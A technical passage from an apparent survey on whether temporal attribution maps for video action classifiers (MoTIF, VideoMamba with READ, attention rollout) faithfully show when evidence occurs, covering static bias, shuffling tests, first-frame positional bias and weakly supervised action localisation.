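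Removing evidence is a better test of whether it lasts. Knab and colleagues set concepts to zero and counted how many predictions changed. On Breakfast, zeroing the most influential concept in every window changed about 50% of predictions, while zeroing the most influential single concept in a single window changed under 5%. We would expect this if the same evidence keeps recurring, although, as they point out, the second edit is also much smaller.

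### Models that can do without the timing

Suppose a classifier recognises "throwing a ball" from the playing field. The field is visible in every frame, so no moment matters more to the classifier than another, even if the throw takes half a second. A uniform map would then be faithful to the model, but anyone who took it to mean that the throw lasted the whole clip would be wrong.

*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) uses the term static bias for this reliance on objects and scenery instead of human movement. It is called background bias when the background drives the prediction and single-frame bias when one frame is enough to make it.

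The usual test is to shuffle the clip and see whether accuracy falls. Knab and colleagues ran it on one version of MoTIF:

| Accuracy (%) | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sequences | 87.0 | 21.1 |
| Breakfast | 87.3 | 85.2–86.6 |
| HMDB51 | 79.9 | 77.1–78.5 |
| UCF101 | 94.7 | 94.5–94.6 |
| SSv2 | 30.0 | 26.9–27.4 |

Each step of a synthetic sequence is a list of 1,024 numbers rather than an image. Of these numbers, 30% follow one of five patterns over time (rising, falling, U-shaped, inverted U or oscillating), and the rest are noise. The pattern determines the sequence's class. Shuffling the steps lowers MoTIF's score to about 20%, the level expected from guessing, so MoTIF can use order when the task requires it.

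A concept model that averages the steps, and so can't use order, scored 35.5% on this task, so Knab and colleagues' claim that only order can solve it isn't quite right. The averages must carry some information about the class, perhaps because a U-shaped sequence has more low values than an inverted one, but that information doesn't explain MoTIF's 87%.

The small drops on real videos are harder to interpret. They suggest that MoTIF gets most of its correct answers without using the order of the windows, but they don't show that it ignores movement. The test shuffles whole windows, and the encoder used here summarises several frames from each one, so movement inside a window survives. A 48-frame clip has only three windows, so a random shuffle leaves their order unchanged one time in six. Vasu and colleagues also note that shuffling fails on circular motions, since the shuffled frames of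 someone stirring a pot may still look like stirring.

### Order and moment are different things

A model can depend on a single frame even if the order of the frames doesn't affect its predictions, and MoTIF's design shows why. MoTIF gets information about the order of its windows only from the position signal. Without that signal, shuffling the windows would rearrange their weights in the same way and leave every prediction unchanged. The temporal profile could still have a tall peak, which would move with its window.

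The removal results support the same conclusion. On Breakfast, where shuffling lowered performance by at most 2.1 points, Knab and colleagues set every concept to zero in the four most influential windows of each video. This changed 27% of predictions, while doing the same to four random windows changed 4%. A few of the 65 or so windows in a typical Breakfast video therefore affect the prediction far more than the rest.

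*Moment-Video* (2026) made a similar comparison with three models that answer questions about brief events. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 points, while removing the frames that showed the event lowered it by 7.7 to 15.0 points on an annotated subset. The difference was clearest for questions that depend on whether an event is visible at all, where accuracy held steady or rose under shuffling but fell in all three models when the event was removed. A faithful map for such a question should have a peak, even though the shuffling result alone would suggest that the model ignores time.

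### How common static bias is

*Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2019) examined which actions need temporal information. The researchers tested people because how much a network's performance drops when frames are shuffled depends on how well the network represents time, as well as on the action. They shuffled the frames rather than showing a single one because a single frame also loses some of the appearance information.

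Shuffled video is unpleasant to watch, and people still try to see movement in it. The researchers therefore showed the frames as a slide show that alternated between the left and right halves of the screen, which removed any impression of motion. For each clip, annotators chose from 5 to 15 related actions. A class counted as temporal if people recognised it well in normal clips but recognition fell in shuffled ones by more than 40 points for Kinetics, or 60 for Something-Something, the earlier version of SSv2. They also added classes that often caused confusion.

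Only 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes qualified. The largest drop, 73 points, was for ski jumping, which people confused with other kinds of skiing. The drop for sneezing was 47 points, because in shuffled clips it looks like yawning or blowing one's nose. People could still recognise many Something-Something classes, although its creators designed the dataset to stop objects from giving the action away. So for many classes, a classifier may lose nothing by ignoring frame order.

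Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured static bias inside the networks. They call information static if a single frame provides it, and dynamic if it takes several. They compared each network's response to two kinds of video pair:

- Static pairs have the same visual style, but with the frames in a different random order.
- Dynamic pairs show the same movement in two visual styles, with different colours and textures.

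If a channel responds similarly to the two videos of a static pair but not to those of a dynamic pair, it mainly encodes static information. Nearly all the single-stream networks trained on Kinetics-400, including the transformers, were heavily static. Several 3D convolutional networks had about as few dynamic channels as C2D, which uses 2D convolutions. The single-stream exception was a network that takes in many closely spaced frames. SlowFast, which combines such a stream with a slower one, also had many dynamic channels in its fast stream.

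This measure doesn't predict a flat map either. The researchers averaged each channel over the clip before comparing videos. A channel that responds to an apple in mid-air is active only briefly. Shuffling would leave its average unchanged, so the measure would count it as static. A network full of such channels could still have very sharp temporal profiles.

Static bias also depends on which static cues the input contains. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) trained VideoMAE V2 and another video transformer to identify people from their basketball free throws. Shuffling the frames in both training and testing lowered accuracy only moderately with ordinary video, but it lowered accuracy much more with silhouettes, which hide faces and shirts, especially for VideoMAE V2. The same network can therefore use frame order when given silhouettes and largely do without it when given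 ordinary video.

### Shuffling tests since 2025

Some recent studies of models that combine video with language conclude more from the shuffling test than it can support. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling the frames barely affected these models. Qwen2.5-VL's score on one set of emotion clips even rose, from 0.245 to 0.251. The paper treats a similar result for Qwen3-VL as definitive evidence that the model handles a video as an unordered bag of frames. Models without a language component did far worse when the frames were shuffled, so order does carry usable information in such clips. But even if a model ignores order, a single frame can still be decisive. Qwen2.5-VL's score was also so low before shuffling that it had little room to fall.

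The benchmark may also be the cause. *What Happens When* (2025) found that the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision did well on shuffled videos, and concluded that existing benchmarks often don't require temporal understanding. The paper suggests that the models infer a familiar sequence of events from isolated frames. For example, a single frame of someone beside a cake with lit candles is enough to infer that they will probably blow them out, whatever order the frames come in.

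Training can make the same models much more sensitive to frame order. In *ORDO* (2026), shuffling or reversing the frames of a motion benchmark lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points, and lowered those of versions trained on order-dependent questions by 24 to 30. Keeping pairs of neighbouring frames together recovered only 1.4 to 1.5 points, so very short-range movement accounted for little of the drop. This result is relevant to the objection to MoTIF's whole-window shuffling, but MoTIF's standard windows are eight times as long as these pairs, and far more can happen within them.

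*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) uses a better set of tests for models that match video with text. Its training method raised scores on two test sets by 10.7 and 12.6 points, and shuffling removed almost all of the gains. Reversing the clips is more informative because it leads to a specific mistake, such as taking "open" for "close". One trained model scored 65.3 on normal clips and 43.2 on reversed ones, where the untrained model scored 50.1. The researchers also showed the models only the first or second half of each clip, to test whether they were just recognising an action's end state, such as an open door. They concluded that the gains came mainly from temporal order.

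### An almost empty mask

A map based on removing frames can show that a model doesn't use timing by shrinking to almost nothing, as the motion mask can in the factored method of Vasu and colleagues. Attention weights can't all shrink this way because they have to add up to one.

They used this to look for verbs that the classifier might be recognising from still images. They grouped 200 EGTEA Gaze+ clips by predicted verb and looked for classes with few kept frames and high confidence:

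| Verb | Average confidence | Average frames kept, out of 8 | Number of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wash" | 89.5% | 0.8 | 5 |
| "Cut" | 84.9% | 1.4 | 10 |
| "Close" | 87.5% | 1.67 | 3 |
| "Move around" | 77.6% | 1.5 | 4 |

For "wash", the mask keeps less than one frame on average, and the classifier is about 90% confident. Vasu and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be recognising a sink and running water. The result for "close", though based on only three clips, is perhaps more striking, because a single frame of a hand on a cupboard door doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing.

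They say that the mask doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, and the way the method fills in dropped frames is another reason for caution. An average of 0.80 over five clips means four kept frames in total, so at least one clip kept none. With no kept frame to copy, the method still fills each position with another frame, chosen by its distance and mask value, even if that value is below the threshold. If the values are all similar, most frames are replaced by a neighbour, and much of the washing movement survives. An empty mask therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier received a still image.

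To test directly whether the classifier is using a static shortcut, Vasu and colleagues propose filling the whole clip with copies of the frame that has the strongest appearance evidence. The classifier's confidence in "wash" should hardly change if it is using such a shortcut, but should fall if it needs the movement. They also suggest the reverse test, keeping the appearance and altering the movement.

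### Scores too small to make a peak

Even when a concept occurs only once, its map can be almost flat. In MoTIF, the raw attention score between two windows is the product of their concept scores and two learned multipliers. If *p* is the product of the multipliers and $x_t$ is the concept's score in window *t*, then in the row for window *t*, the ratio of the weights on windows *u* and *v* is

$$\frac{\alpha_{t,u}}{\alpha_{t,v}}=\exp\bigl(p\,x_t\,(x_u-x_v)\bigr)$$

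Take an invented clip with four windows in which the concept scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and leave out the position signal. The rows of its concept attention map are:

| Row | *p* = 1 | *p* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each window that scores 0.1 | 0.245, 0.245, 0.265, 0.245 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.43, 0.19 |
| The window that scores 0.9 | 0.198, 0.198, 0.406, 0.198 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

With *p* = 1, three of the four rows look uniform (normalised entropy above 0.999), although the concept appears in only one window. With *p* = 10, the same concept scores produce a clear stripe.

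The rows are flat because each window's own score is used as its query. Where the concept is absent, the query is close to zero, so its products with the keys are all close to zero and nearly equal. A concept that occurs briefly in a long video will therefore have mostly flat rows unless *p* is large.

Now suppose the concept is present throughout, with scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. With *p* = 1, the row for a window that scores 0.8 is again 0.245, 0.245, 0.265, 0.245. The rows match because they depend on the window's score multiplied by the gap between the highest score and the others, which is 0.1 × 0.8 when the concept occurs once and 0.8 × 0.1 when it persists. So the same nearly flat row can come from either case. Only the row for the highest-scoring window differs, with a largest weight of 0.406 when the concept occurs once and 0.267 when it persists.

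The raw concept scores in MoTIF are cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1. If they are also non-negative and *p* is 1, no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another in the same row. Training can increase *p*, but it doesn't directly favor values that make the map readable. Because each concept has its own multipliers, a flatter map for "paddle" than for "bagel" may reflect a smaller *p* rather than a more persistent object.

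Rescaling each row for display, as STAA does for each frame, would turn the difference between 0.245 and 0.265 into a full-strength stripe.

### Methods that smooth

MoTIF's window weights pass through another softmax, with a temperature τ. For three windows that score 2, 1 and 0 for a class, the weights are:

| Temperature | Window weights | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.40 |
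| 1 (default) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.99 |

The evidence in the three windows is the same in every row. MoTIF's accuracy hardly changes with the temperature, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer a sharp profile to a flat one. Knab and colleagues suggest that users choose whichever sharpness they want.

The flat profile is still accurate when MoTIF itself pools at a temperature of 5, because its class score then responds about equally to small changes in any of the three windows. The profile would be misleading only if someone drew the map at a different temperature from the one the model used for pooling.

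Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, can hide a peak even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose that every layer has perfectly uniform attention, represented by a matrix *U* whose entries are all equal and whose rows add up to one. Rollout mixes *U* half and half with the identity matrix. Since *U* multiplied by itself is still *U*, the product over *L* layers is

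$$\Bigl(\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 U\Bigr)^L=0.5^L\,I+(1-0.5^L)\,U$$

The identity part keeps each token connected to its own starting frame. It shrinks to 25% after two layers, 1.6% after six and 0.02% after twelve.

This can nearly erase a real peak. For example, suppose a model has twelve layers, a readout token and one token for each of eight frames. If attention is uniform in the first eleven layers and the readout puts all its attention on frame 5 in the last layer, rollout gives frame 5 a weight of 0.1113 and every other frame 0.1111. If instead every token puts all its attention on frame 5 in the first layer and attention is uniform in the other eleven, frame 5 gets 0.56 and the others about 0.06 each.

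So rollout tends to preserve early peaks and flatten late ones. This is reasonable if the tokens have mixed as much as rollout assumes, because by the last layer the token that began as frame 5 would contain a little of every token. But if attention adds only a small vector to each token, the tokens stay much more distinct than rollout's equal mix implies, and the true profile could have a clear peak. Real layers are rarely uniform, so the effect is usually weaker than in this example.

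### Telling the causes apart

The easiest check is to plot the scores before any softmax. In MoTIF, these are the concept's similarity in each window and the class score of each window. Similarity that is high throughout suggests lasting evidence, while similarity that is low throughout suggests that the concept is absent. A spike means that the windows differ in a way the attention map does not show.

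| Suspected cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting evidence | Remove the concept from one window, then from all of them | Only the full removal changes the prediction |
| Unused timing | Fill the clip with copies of one frame, trying each frame in turn | The prediction survives with almost any frame |
| Small scores | Compare the raw scores with the attention weights | One window stands out only in the raw scores |
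| Smoothing | Look at single layers, heads and patches, and at the window scores before pooling | A peak appears that the combined map lacks |

If the prediction stays the same in the still-frame test, the model doesn't need movement in that clip. A changed prediction is less informative, because the model may need movement or the frozen clip may just be too unlike its training data.

Lasting evidence can also pass the still-frame test, since any frame of the kayaking clip shows a paddle. To check whether the model recognises the action or the scene, one could run it on footage from just before the action starts or after it ends. If the model still predicts "kayaking" when an empty kayak is drifting on the water, the scene is enough to produce that prediction.

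A peak that appears only after sharpening needs its own test, because a high enough multiplier will turn even the 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 channel into a stripe. Removing the window at the peak should change the prediction more often than removing a random one. If it doesn't, the peak may still be real. Kowal and colleagues found when they developed VTCD that transformers often compensate for the loss of a single concept, and they may do the same for a single window. A further test is to also remove the windows that most resemble the peak, and compare the result with removing an equally large random group.

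## Why a map peaks at the wrong moment

A map with a sharp peak can mislead more than a flat one, because it appears to show when the evidence occurred. A peak is misplaced if it falls at a moment that did not drive the prediction or that lies outside the labelled action. For example, a map may peak at the replay of a goal, which is outside the labelled action but may still have driven the prediction. Other misplaced peaks come from how the network or the attribution method handles frames, and some of these would appear even if the clip contained only noise.

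### Weight on a token is not weight on its frame

A token in the last layer of a transformer may carry information from other frames. Suppose a hand lets go of a plate in frame 2, and an early layer copies information about this into the token for frame 6. A last-layer map may then peak at frame 6, even though the evidence came from frame 2.

It's hard to say how far such mixing goes in practice, and the measurements come from models of text. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that after one layer, less than a third of the median token's content (30.6%) comes from the word it started as. That word is still the largest single contributor throughout the first three layers, but by the last two layers another word contributes more in 30% of cases. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applied a different measure to a translation model and found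 that 41% of a token's content in the last layer still came from its own word, compared with an average of around 10% in the earlier work. So the size of the problem depends a good deal on the model and the measure. Mixing may also do less harm in video than in text, since a token that has absorbed content from neighbouring frames still points to roughly the right moment. The harm comes from transfers between distant frames.

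Better weights within a layer don't solve this. *Contribution Weights* (2026) scores each token by its attention weight and by the size and direction of what it adds to the output. In tests that removed the lowest-ranked tokens from language models, this score identified unimportant tokens better than raw attention did, for every model, dataset and removal rate. But it still ranks the tokens within a layer, so if the token for frame 6 carries the information about the release, that token gets the credit under either score.

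MoTIF's "local" concepts can be misplaced in the same way, because Knab and colleagues calculate their contributions after temporal attention. An invented channel shows how much difference this can make. Let a concept score 0.9 in one window and 0.1 in the three others, and let *p* again be the product of the query and key multipliers. With a value multiplier of 1 and no position signal, attention changes the scores as follows:

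| | Windows without the concept | Window with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After attention, *p* = 10 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| After attention, *p* = 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| After attention, *p* = −1 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

With *p* = 1, windows without the concept score nearly three-quarters as high as the window that contains it. With *p* = −1, the order reverses, and the windows without the concept score highest. In general, within one clip, the updated score either rises or falls as the original score increases, depending on whether *p* and the value multiplier have the same sign. The published formulas allow either sign.

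Other parts of the block can change the outcome. MoTIF normalises the scores across concepts in each window, which may again change how the windows compare. If the block also adds the original score back after attention, as transformers usually do, the window with the concept again has the highest score in all three cases. One could test how local a contribution is by setting the concept's raw score to zero in every other window before attention and measuring how much of the contribution remains.

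### Positions with an advantage

Some positions in a sequence attract attention weight whatever they contain. In a video transformer, attention weights depend on the tokens' position vectors as well as their content. *vid-TLDR* (2024) separates the two influences by drawing attention maps from the position vectors alone, from the content alone and from both together. The position vectors pull attention towards the early frames. The paper attributes this to the model having learned that the main content of its training clips usually comes at the front or in the middle.

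If early frames usually contain the action, a model biased towards them will often be right, and a map that shows this bias is faithful to the model. The map misleads when the action comes late and the reader assumes the early peak reflects an event in the clip rather than the model's bias.

Causal attention, which lets each frame draw only on itself and earlier frames, favours early frames for a simpler reason. Suppose each of four frames attends equally to itself and all earlier frames. After one layer, the last frame's token contains a quarter of each frame. After two layers, if we ignore residual connections, 52% of it comes from the first frame, 27% from the second, 15% from the third and 6% from the last. The first frame's share grows because every later token contains it and passes it on.

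*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives a general analysis of this effect, which grows with depth. Many models also use position encodings that weaken attention between distant tokens. These encodings counteract the effect, so the favoured position need not be at either end.

One possible remedy is to subtract the bias. *ShaRP* (2025), a method for discarding tokens in video-language models, includes an example in which attention leans towards late frames although the question concerns the middle of the video. The method runs the model on input without content, treats the resulting attention as an estimate of the positional bias, and subtracts it from the real scores. In the example, attention then concentrates on relevant objects such as hats. This may well help in choosing which tokens to keep, but if the unmodified model did attend to the late frames, the corrected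 map doesn't explain that model, because it describes attention the model never used.

A favoured position can also matter to the output. *RainFusion2.0* (2025) describes a "First Frame Sink" in video generators, related to the attention sinks in language models, and reports that omitting attention that involves the first frame makes the generated video noticeably worse.

### The first frame in VideoMamba

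The clearest measurements of positional peaks come from a model without attention. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VideoMamba*, replaced it with a state-space model. At step *s*, the model shrinks its running state and adds something from the new token:

$$h_s=a_s\odot h_{s-1}+b_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the fraction of each part of the state that the model keeps, $b_s$ is what the token adds, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Both $a_s$ and $b_s$ depend on the input, so the model can keep some tokens longer than others.

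Each block scans the sequence in both directions. The classification token, which again serves as the readout, comes first in the sequence, followed by the patches of each frame in chronological order. The token therefore receives nothing from the video in the forward scan. The backward scan runs from the final frame to the first and ends at the token, so the first frame's patches enter the state just before the readout.

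In a 16-frame clip with 196 patches per frame, the signal from a patch in the last frame passes through 2,940 more steps than the signal from the same patch in the first. If every step retained 99.9% of the state, an addition from the first frame would arrive about 19 times as strong as an equal addition from the last. This advantage depends on where the model places its classification token. Vim, the image model on which VideoMamba builds, places it in the middle of the sequence, which in a video would presumably favour the middle frames.

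Trędowicz and colleagues measured how often the temporal profiles of different methods peak at the first frame, frame 0. They compared their own method, READ, with integrated gradients, Layer-CAM and MambaLRP. Layer-CAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, whereas Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over the clip. MambaLRP, introduced in *MambaLRP* (2024), passes the class score backwards through the layers as "relevance", using rules meant to keep the total constant.

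On 300 Kinetics-400 clips with the small version of VideoMamba, the peak fell on frame 0 in 86.7% of clips for Layer-CAM, 67.0% for MambaLRP, 28.0% for READ and 14.7% for integrated gradients. A method that chose frames at random would do so in 6.2%. The ranges across three model sizes were:

| Peak at frame 0 (% of clips) | SSv2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.2 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
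| Layer-CAM | 29.0–89.3 | 36.7–87.3 | 16.0–71.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.7–18.3 | 14.7–26.0 | 9.0–11.7 |
| MambaLRP | 23.3–35.7 | 44.3–67.0 | 7.0–12.7 |
| READ | 3.3–8.3 | 12.3–28.0 | 1.0–3.7 |

These figures alone don't prove that the peaks are wrong, because the evidence in real clips may be spread unevenly across the frames. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore also ran the methods on 40 clips of pure noise, where no frame contains more evidence than another. With the SSv2 model, the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the clip was −0.72 for MambaLRP, meaning its scores tended to fall from the first frame to the last. The correlation was 0.07 for READ and 0.04 for random scores. With the Kinetics model, READ's scores also tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.29, compared with about −0.5 for MambaLRP and Layer-CAM.

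### How READ divides up the running state

READ relies on the fact that the running state is a sum. Once the clip has fixed the values of $a_s$, one can write out the state at the readout position $s^*$ as

$$h_{s^*}=\sum_{s}\Bigl(\prod_{r=s+1}^{s^*}a_r\Bigr)\odot b_s$$

Each term is one token's contribution, shrunk by every later step. This decomposition is exact within a block and needs only one forward pass.

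READ next measures how much each term contributed to the class score. VideoMamba normalises the final vector before it calculates the class scores, so a contribution that only makes the vector longer has no effect. READ therefore projects each term onto the direction that changes the score. The median block moves the vector by 24% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%. Because these moves can be so large, READ averages the direction along the block's path instead of using its value at the end.

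A small convolution before each scan mixes each token with the ones before it in scan order, which shifts credit to the wrong patch. READ uses the convolution's weights to return the credit to the patches it came from, moving it by 1.16 patches on average. The credit stays within the same frame, so this step corrects the spatial map more than its timing.

READ also reduces the score of any patch to which different parts of the network contribute with opposite signs. If two parts contribute +3 and −2, the contributions sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to 5. READ multiplies the first sum by the square of 1/5, which gives a score of 0.04.

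Finally, it averages the scores over each frame and divides by the square root of how much could have reached the readout from that frame, whatever its content and whatever the class. In an invented three-frame clip, the calculation looks like this:

| | First frame | Middle frame | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the class | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Share that reaches the readout | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
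| Size of what arrives | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Signed contribution | −0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| After the division | −0.89 | +0.63 | +1.34 |

A map of the contributions' absolute values would peak at the first frame, even though that frame counts against the class. The signed contributions peak at the last frame, and the division makes that peak clearer.

The signs help only when the evidence varies. If every frame had evidence of +1, the signed contributions would be 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the division would still leave 0.89, 0.63 and 0.45. This might partly explain why READ favours the first frame on Kinetics-400, where scenery often supports the class throughout a clip. It can't be the whole reason, because the Kinetics model also produced a slope on noise.

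The division is also questionable, because evidence that fades before it reaches the readout does contribute less to that block's output. Undoing some of the fading brings the profile closer to how strong the evidence was in each frame, but further from how much of it the readout received.

### How often the peak falls inside the labelled step

Trędowicz and colleagues tested temporal localisation on COIN's labelled steps, using three scores:

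- Peak in step is the share of clips in which the highest-weighted frame lies inside the labelled step.
- Mass in step is the share of the positive weight that falls on frames inside the step.
- Temporal IoU (intersection over union) takes the top quarter of the frames and the frames of the labelled step, and divides the number in both sets by the number in either.

Suppose a 32-frame clip has a labelled step of 16 frames, and 6 of the 8 top-ranked frames lie inside it. The step and the top-ranked frames together cover 18 frames, so the temporal IoU is 6/18, or 0.33. Even if all 8 top-ranked frames lay inside the step, the IoU would be only 0.5.

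More than 7,000 of COIN's videos are no longer available online. The localisation results come from 300 of the remaining test clips, again with three model sizes:

| Method | Peak in step | Mass in step | Temporal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static centre | 7% | – | 0.11 |
| Random | 44–52% | 50% | 0.17–0.18 |
| Layer-CAM | 18–37% | 34–45% | 0.16–0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 46–49% | 50% | 0.18 |
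| MambaLRP | 47–50% | 55–57% | 0.22 |
| READ | 53–59% | 60–61% | 0.24 |

The random scores are near one half because the labelled steps take up about half of the sampled frames. READ's peak is only 3 to 9 points better than random. With 300 clips, the standard error of such a percentage is nearly 3 points, so for one of the three model sizes the advantage could easily be noise. The gain in mass in step is steadier, at about 10 points for every size.

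The centre control's 7% needs a different explanation. This control marks the middle of the picture in every frame, so its temporal profile is flat and all 32 frames tie for the peak. Software usually breaks such a tie by returning the first value, which here would be frame 0. If that's what happened, the 7% is the share of clips whose labelled step includes the first frame.

This would also explain why Layer-CAM does worse than random. With the small model, 72% of its peaks fall on frame 0. If 7% of those peaks and half of the others fall inside the step, the score would be 19%, close to the measured 18%. Layer-CAM's poor localisation for this model may therefore come almost entirely from its bias towards frame 0.

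The same reasoning makes READ's lead harder to interpret. If steps rarely include the start of a clip, they probably include the middle in more than half of clips, so a control that always chose the middle frame might do as well as READ. Trędowicz and colleagues don't report such a control. For spatial localisation, the centre control matched or beat some attribution methods. On SSv2, its maximum lay inside a labelled hand or object in 70% of frames, compared with 70% for integrated gradients and 66% for Layer-CAM, both with the small model. READ reached 81% and MambaLRP 90%.

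### Does the model depend on the first frame?

Trędowicz and colleagues tested faithfulness by editing the clips. The table gives insertion AUC minus deletion AUC for the small model, first for ranking whole frames and then for ranking patches within each frame:

| Dataset | MambaLRP, frames | READ, frames | MambaLRP, patches | READ, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
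| Kinetics-400 | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.536 | 0.433 |
| COIN | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.564 | 0.467 |

MambaLRP is clearly better than READ at identifying important patches. READ ranks frames better on COIN and very slightly better on Kinetics-400, except with the smallest model, where MambaLRP leads on both datasets.

On SSv2, MambaLRP ranks the frames more faithfully than READ for all three model sizes, even though with the small model its profile peaks at frame 0 in 36% of clips and READ's in 7%. Either the model depends on the first frame more than READ's profile indicates, or MambaLRP ranks the other frames well enough to make up for its bias. Removing the corrections described above raised READ's score on SSv2 from 0.154 to 0.174 but lowered it on Kinetics-400. The penalty for disagreement seems partly responsible for READ's lower score with the corrections on SSv2, since a milder version of the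 penalty improved the frame ranking on both datasets.

Still, both methods find frames that affect the model's predictions. Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked frames, replaced the others with the clip's average and measured accuracy. Accuracy was higher with either method's frames than with evenly spaced ones, which also cover the whole clip. On COIN, a moderate number of selected frames gave higher accuracy than the full video, so some of the other frames were apparently lowering the classifier's accuracy.

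The usual sanity checks wouldn't have revealed the positional bias. Layer-CAM has the strongest first-frame preference of the four methods, yet when Trędowicz and colleagues randomised the network's weights, its maps changed almost completely, with a correlation below 0.1 between old and new. Comparing classes was more informative. Layer-CAM's maps for the predicted class and a random other class had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.77, so much of each map doesn't depend on the class. For READ and MambaLRP, the correlations were close to zero.

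Another control raises a question about what READ leaves out. A VideoMamba block multiplies the scan's output by a gate, a set of numbers that it calculates separately for each token. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the network while replacing some of its internal values with those from another clip. When they replaced only the gate, the model predicted the other clip's class for 88% of 40 pairs on SSv2 and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they instead replaced the values that control the scan, it did so for at most 2%.

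They take this as support for READ, which keeps the gate's values when it scores each token. But READ doesn't trace those values back to the frames that produced them. If the gate largely decides the class, the frames that set it may deserve credit that the map gives to other frames.

READ doesn't undo the mixing of information across frames either. In each block, it credits a token's contribution to the token's original position, even though the token may have absorbed information from other frames in earlier blocks. If a token from a late frame had absorbed evidence about the release of a plate, the late frame would get the credit, as it would in a last-layer attention map.

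Sampling the same video a second earlier or later and drawing the map again can help show whether a peak reflects content or position. If the peak follows the hand or the plate to its new place in the clip, it probably reflects what is on screen. If it stays at frame 0, it probably reflects position, and a useful next test is to replace frame 0 with a copy of frame 1 and compare the change in class score with the change from the same edit elsewhere in the clip. If the score falls much more at the start, the model itself depends on that position, and the map is right about the model even though it gives the wrong time for the action.

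## Evidence for the label and the start and end of the action

Even when neither the network nor the attribution method favours any position, a faithful map may not match the labelled start and end of an action. A classifier only has to name the action, and part of it is often enough. In a javelin throw, for example, the release alone may identify the class, so the run-up adds nothing. The setting can be enough too. *Learning without Prejudice* (2017) points out that videos of diving, breast stroke and front crawl look similar because they all contain a swimming pool. If diving is the only one of the three that a classifier has to recognise, it may identify diving from the pool alone, even when nobody is in it.

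Weakly supervised temporal localisation has long tested how well class evidence can locate actions in time. Researchers train a model on long videos with only a class label for each video, then use its scores over time to mark the start and end of every action. They use the labelled times only to evaluate the result.

### From class labels to start and end times

Ma, Gorti and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Action Selection Learning in Video*, describe a typical procedure:

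1. A pretrained network turns each run of 16 frames, called a snippet, into a vector.
2. A small classifier gives every snippet a score for each class.
3. During training, the model averages the highest-scoring eighth of the snippets for each class and compares the result with the video's label.
4. At test time, the model keeps the snippets that score above a threshold and treats each unbroken run as a proposed action. It repeats this with several thresholds and discards near-duplicates.

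Many versions also learn an attention score for each snippet that all classes share. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, these scores can all be low at once.

Suppose a diving video has 16 snippets and the dive occupies snippets 7 to 10. The classifier gives "diving" a score of 0.9 in snippets 8 and 9, when the diver is in the air, and 0.6 in snippets 7 and 10. It also gives 0.6 to snippets 5, 6, 11 and 12, which show only the pool, and 0.1 to the rest. A threshold of 0.7 keeps snippets 8 and 9, so their temporal IoU with the dive is 2/4, or 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 keeps snippets 5 to 12, and the IoU is 4/8, again 0.5. No threshold recovers the dive exactly, because snippets 7 and 10 have the same score as the four that show only the pool.

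Training does little to correct these scores. An eighth of 16 snippets is two, so the video's score for "diving" is the average of snippets 8 and 9, which is already 0.9. The loss doesn't directly push the model to raise the scores of the other two dive snippets or lower those of the pool snippets.

### Missing parts and added context

Ma and colleagues call it a context error when a model includes related footage without the action, and an actionness error when it misses real action. In one video, players inspect a cricket pitch and the classifier confidently predicts "cricket shot", although nobody plays a shot. In another, someone bowls indoors and the classifier barely responds, because the setting is unusual. The frames around an action can be especially hard to distinguish from it. *Weakly-Supervised Action Localization by Generative Attention Modeling* (2020) gives the example of a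 long jump, where a model also selects the athlete's preparation and the moments after the jump.

Context errors are common even in the snippets that matter most for training. On THUMOS14, only about 63% of the snippets the plain classifier selected contained a labelled action, and the rest were context or background. This is still far better than chance, since about 71% of the frames in these videos show no action.

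Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested in *ACSNet* whether context is enough to identify the class. Their network sorted the snippets of THUMOS14 test videos into action, context and background, and they then measured classification and localisation using each group alone. They scored localisation by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the labelled actions and penalises false alarms.

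| Snippets used | Correct class | Localisation mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled action | 91.4% | 100 |
| Sorted as action | 91.0% | 25.6 |
| Sorted as context | 81.0% | 0.2 |
| Sorted as background | 26.7% | 0.0 |

Context snippets identified the class 81% of the time, only about 10 percentage points less than the action itself, but they were useless for locating the action. However, the network itself classified these snippets as context, so some may show fragments of the action. The score of 0.2 doesn't rule this out, because short fragments would also fail the localisation test.

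### Training the model to cover the whole action

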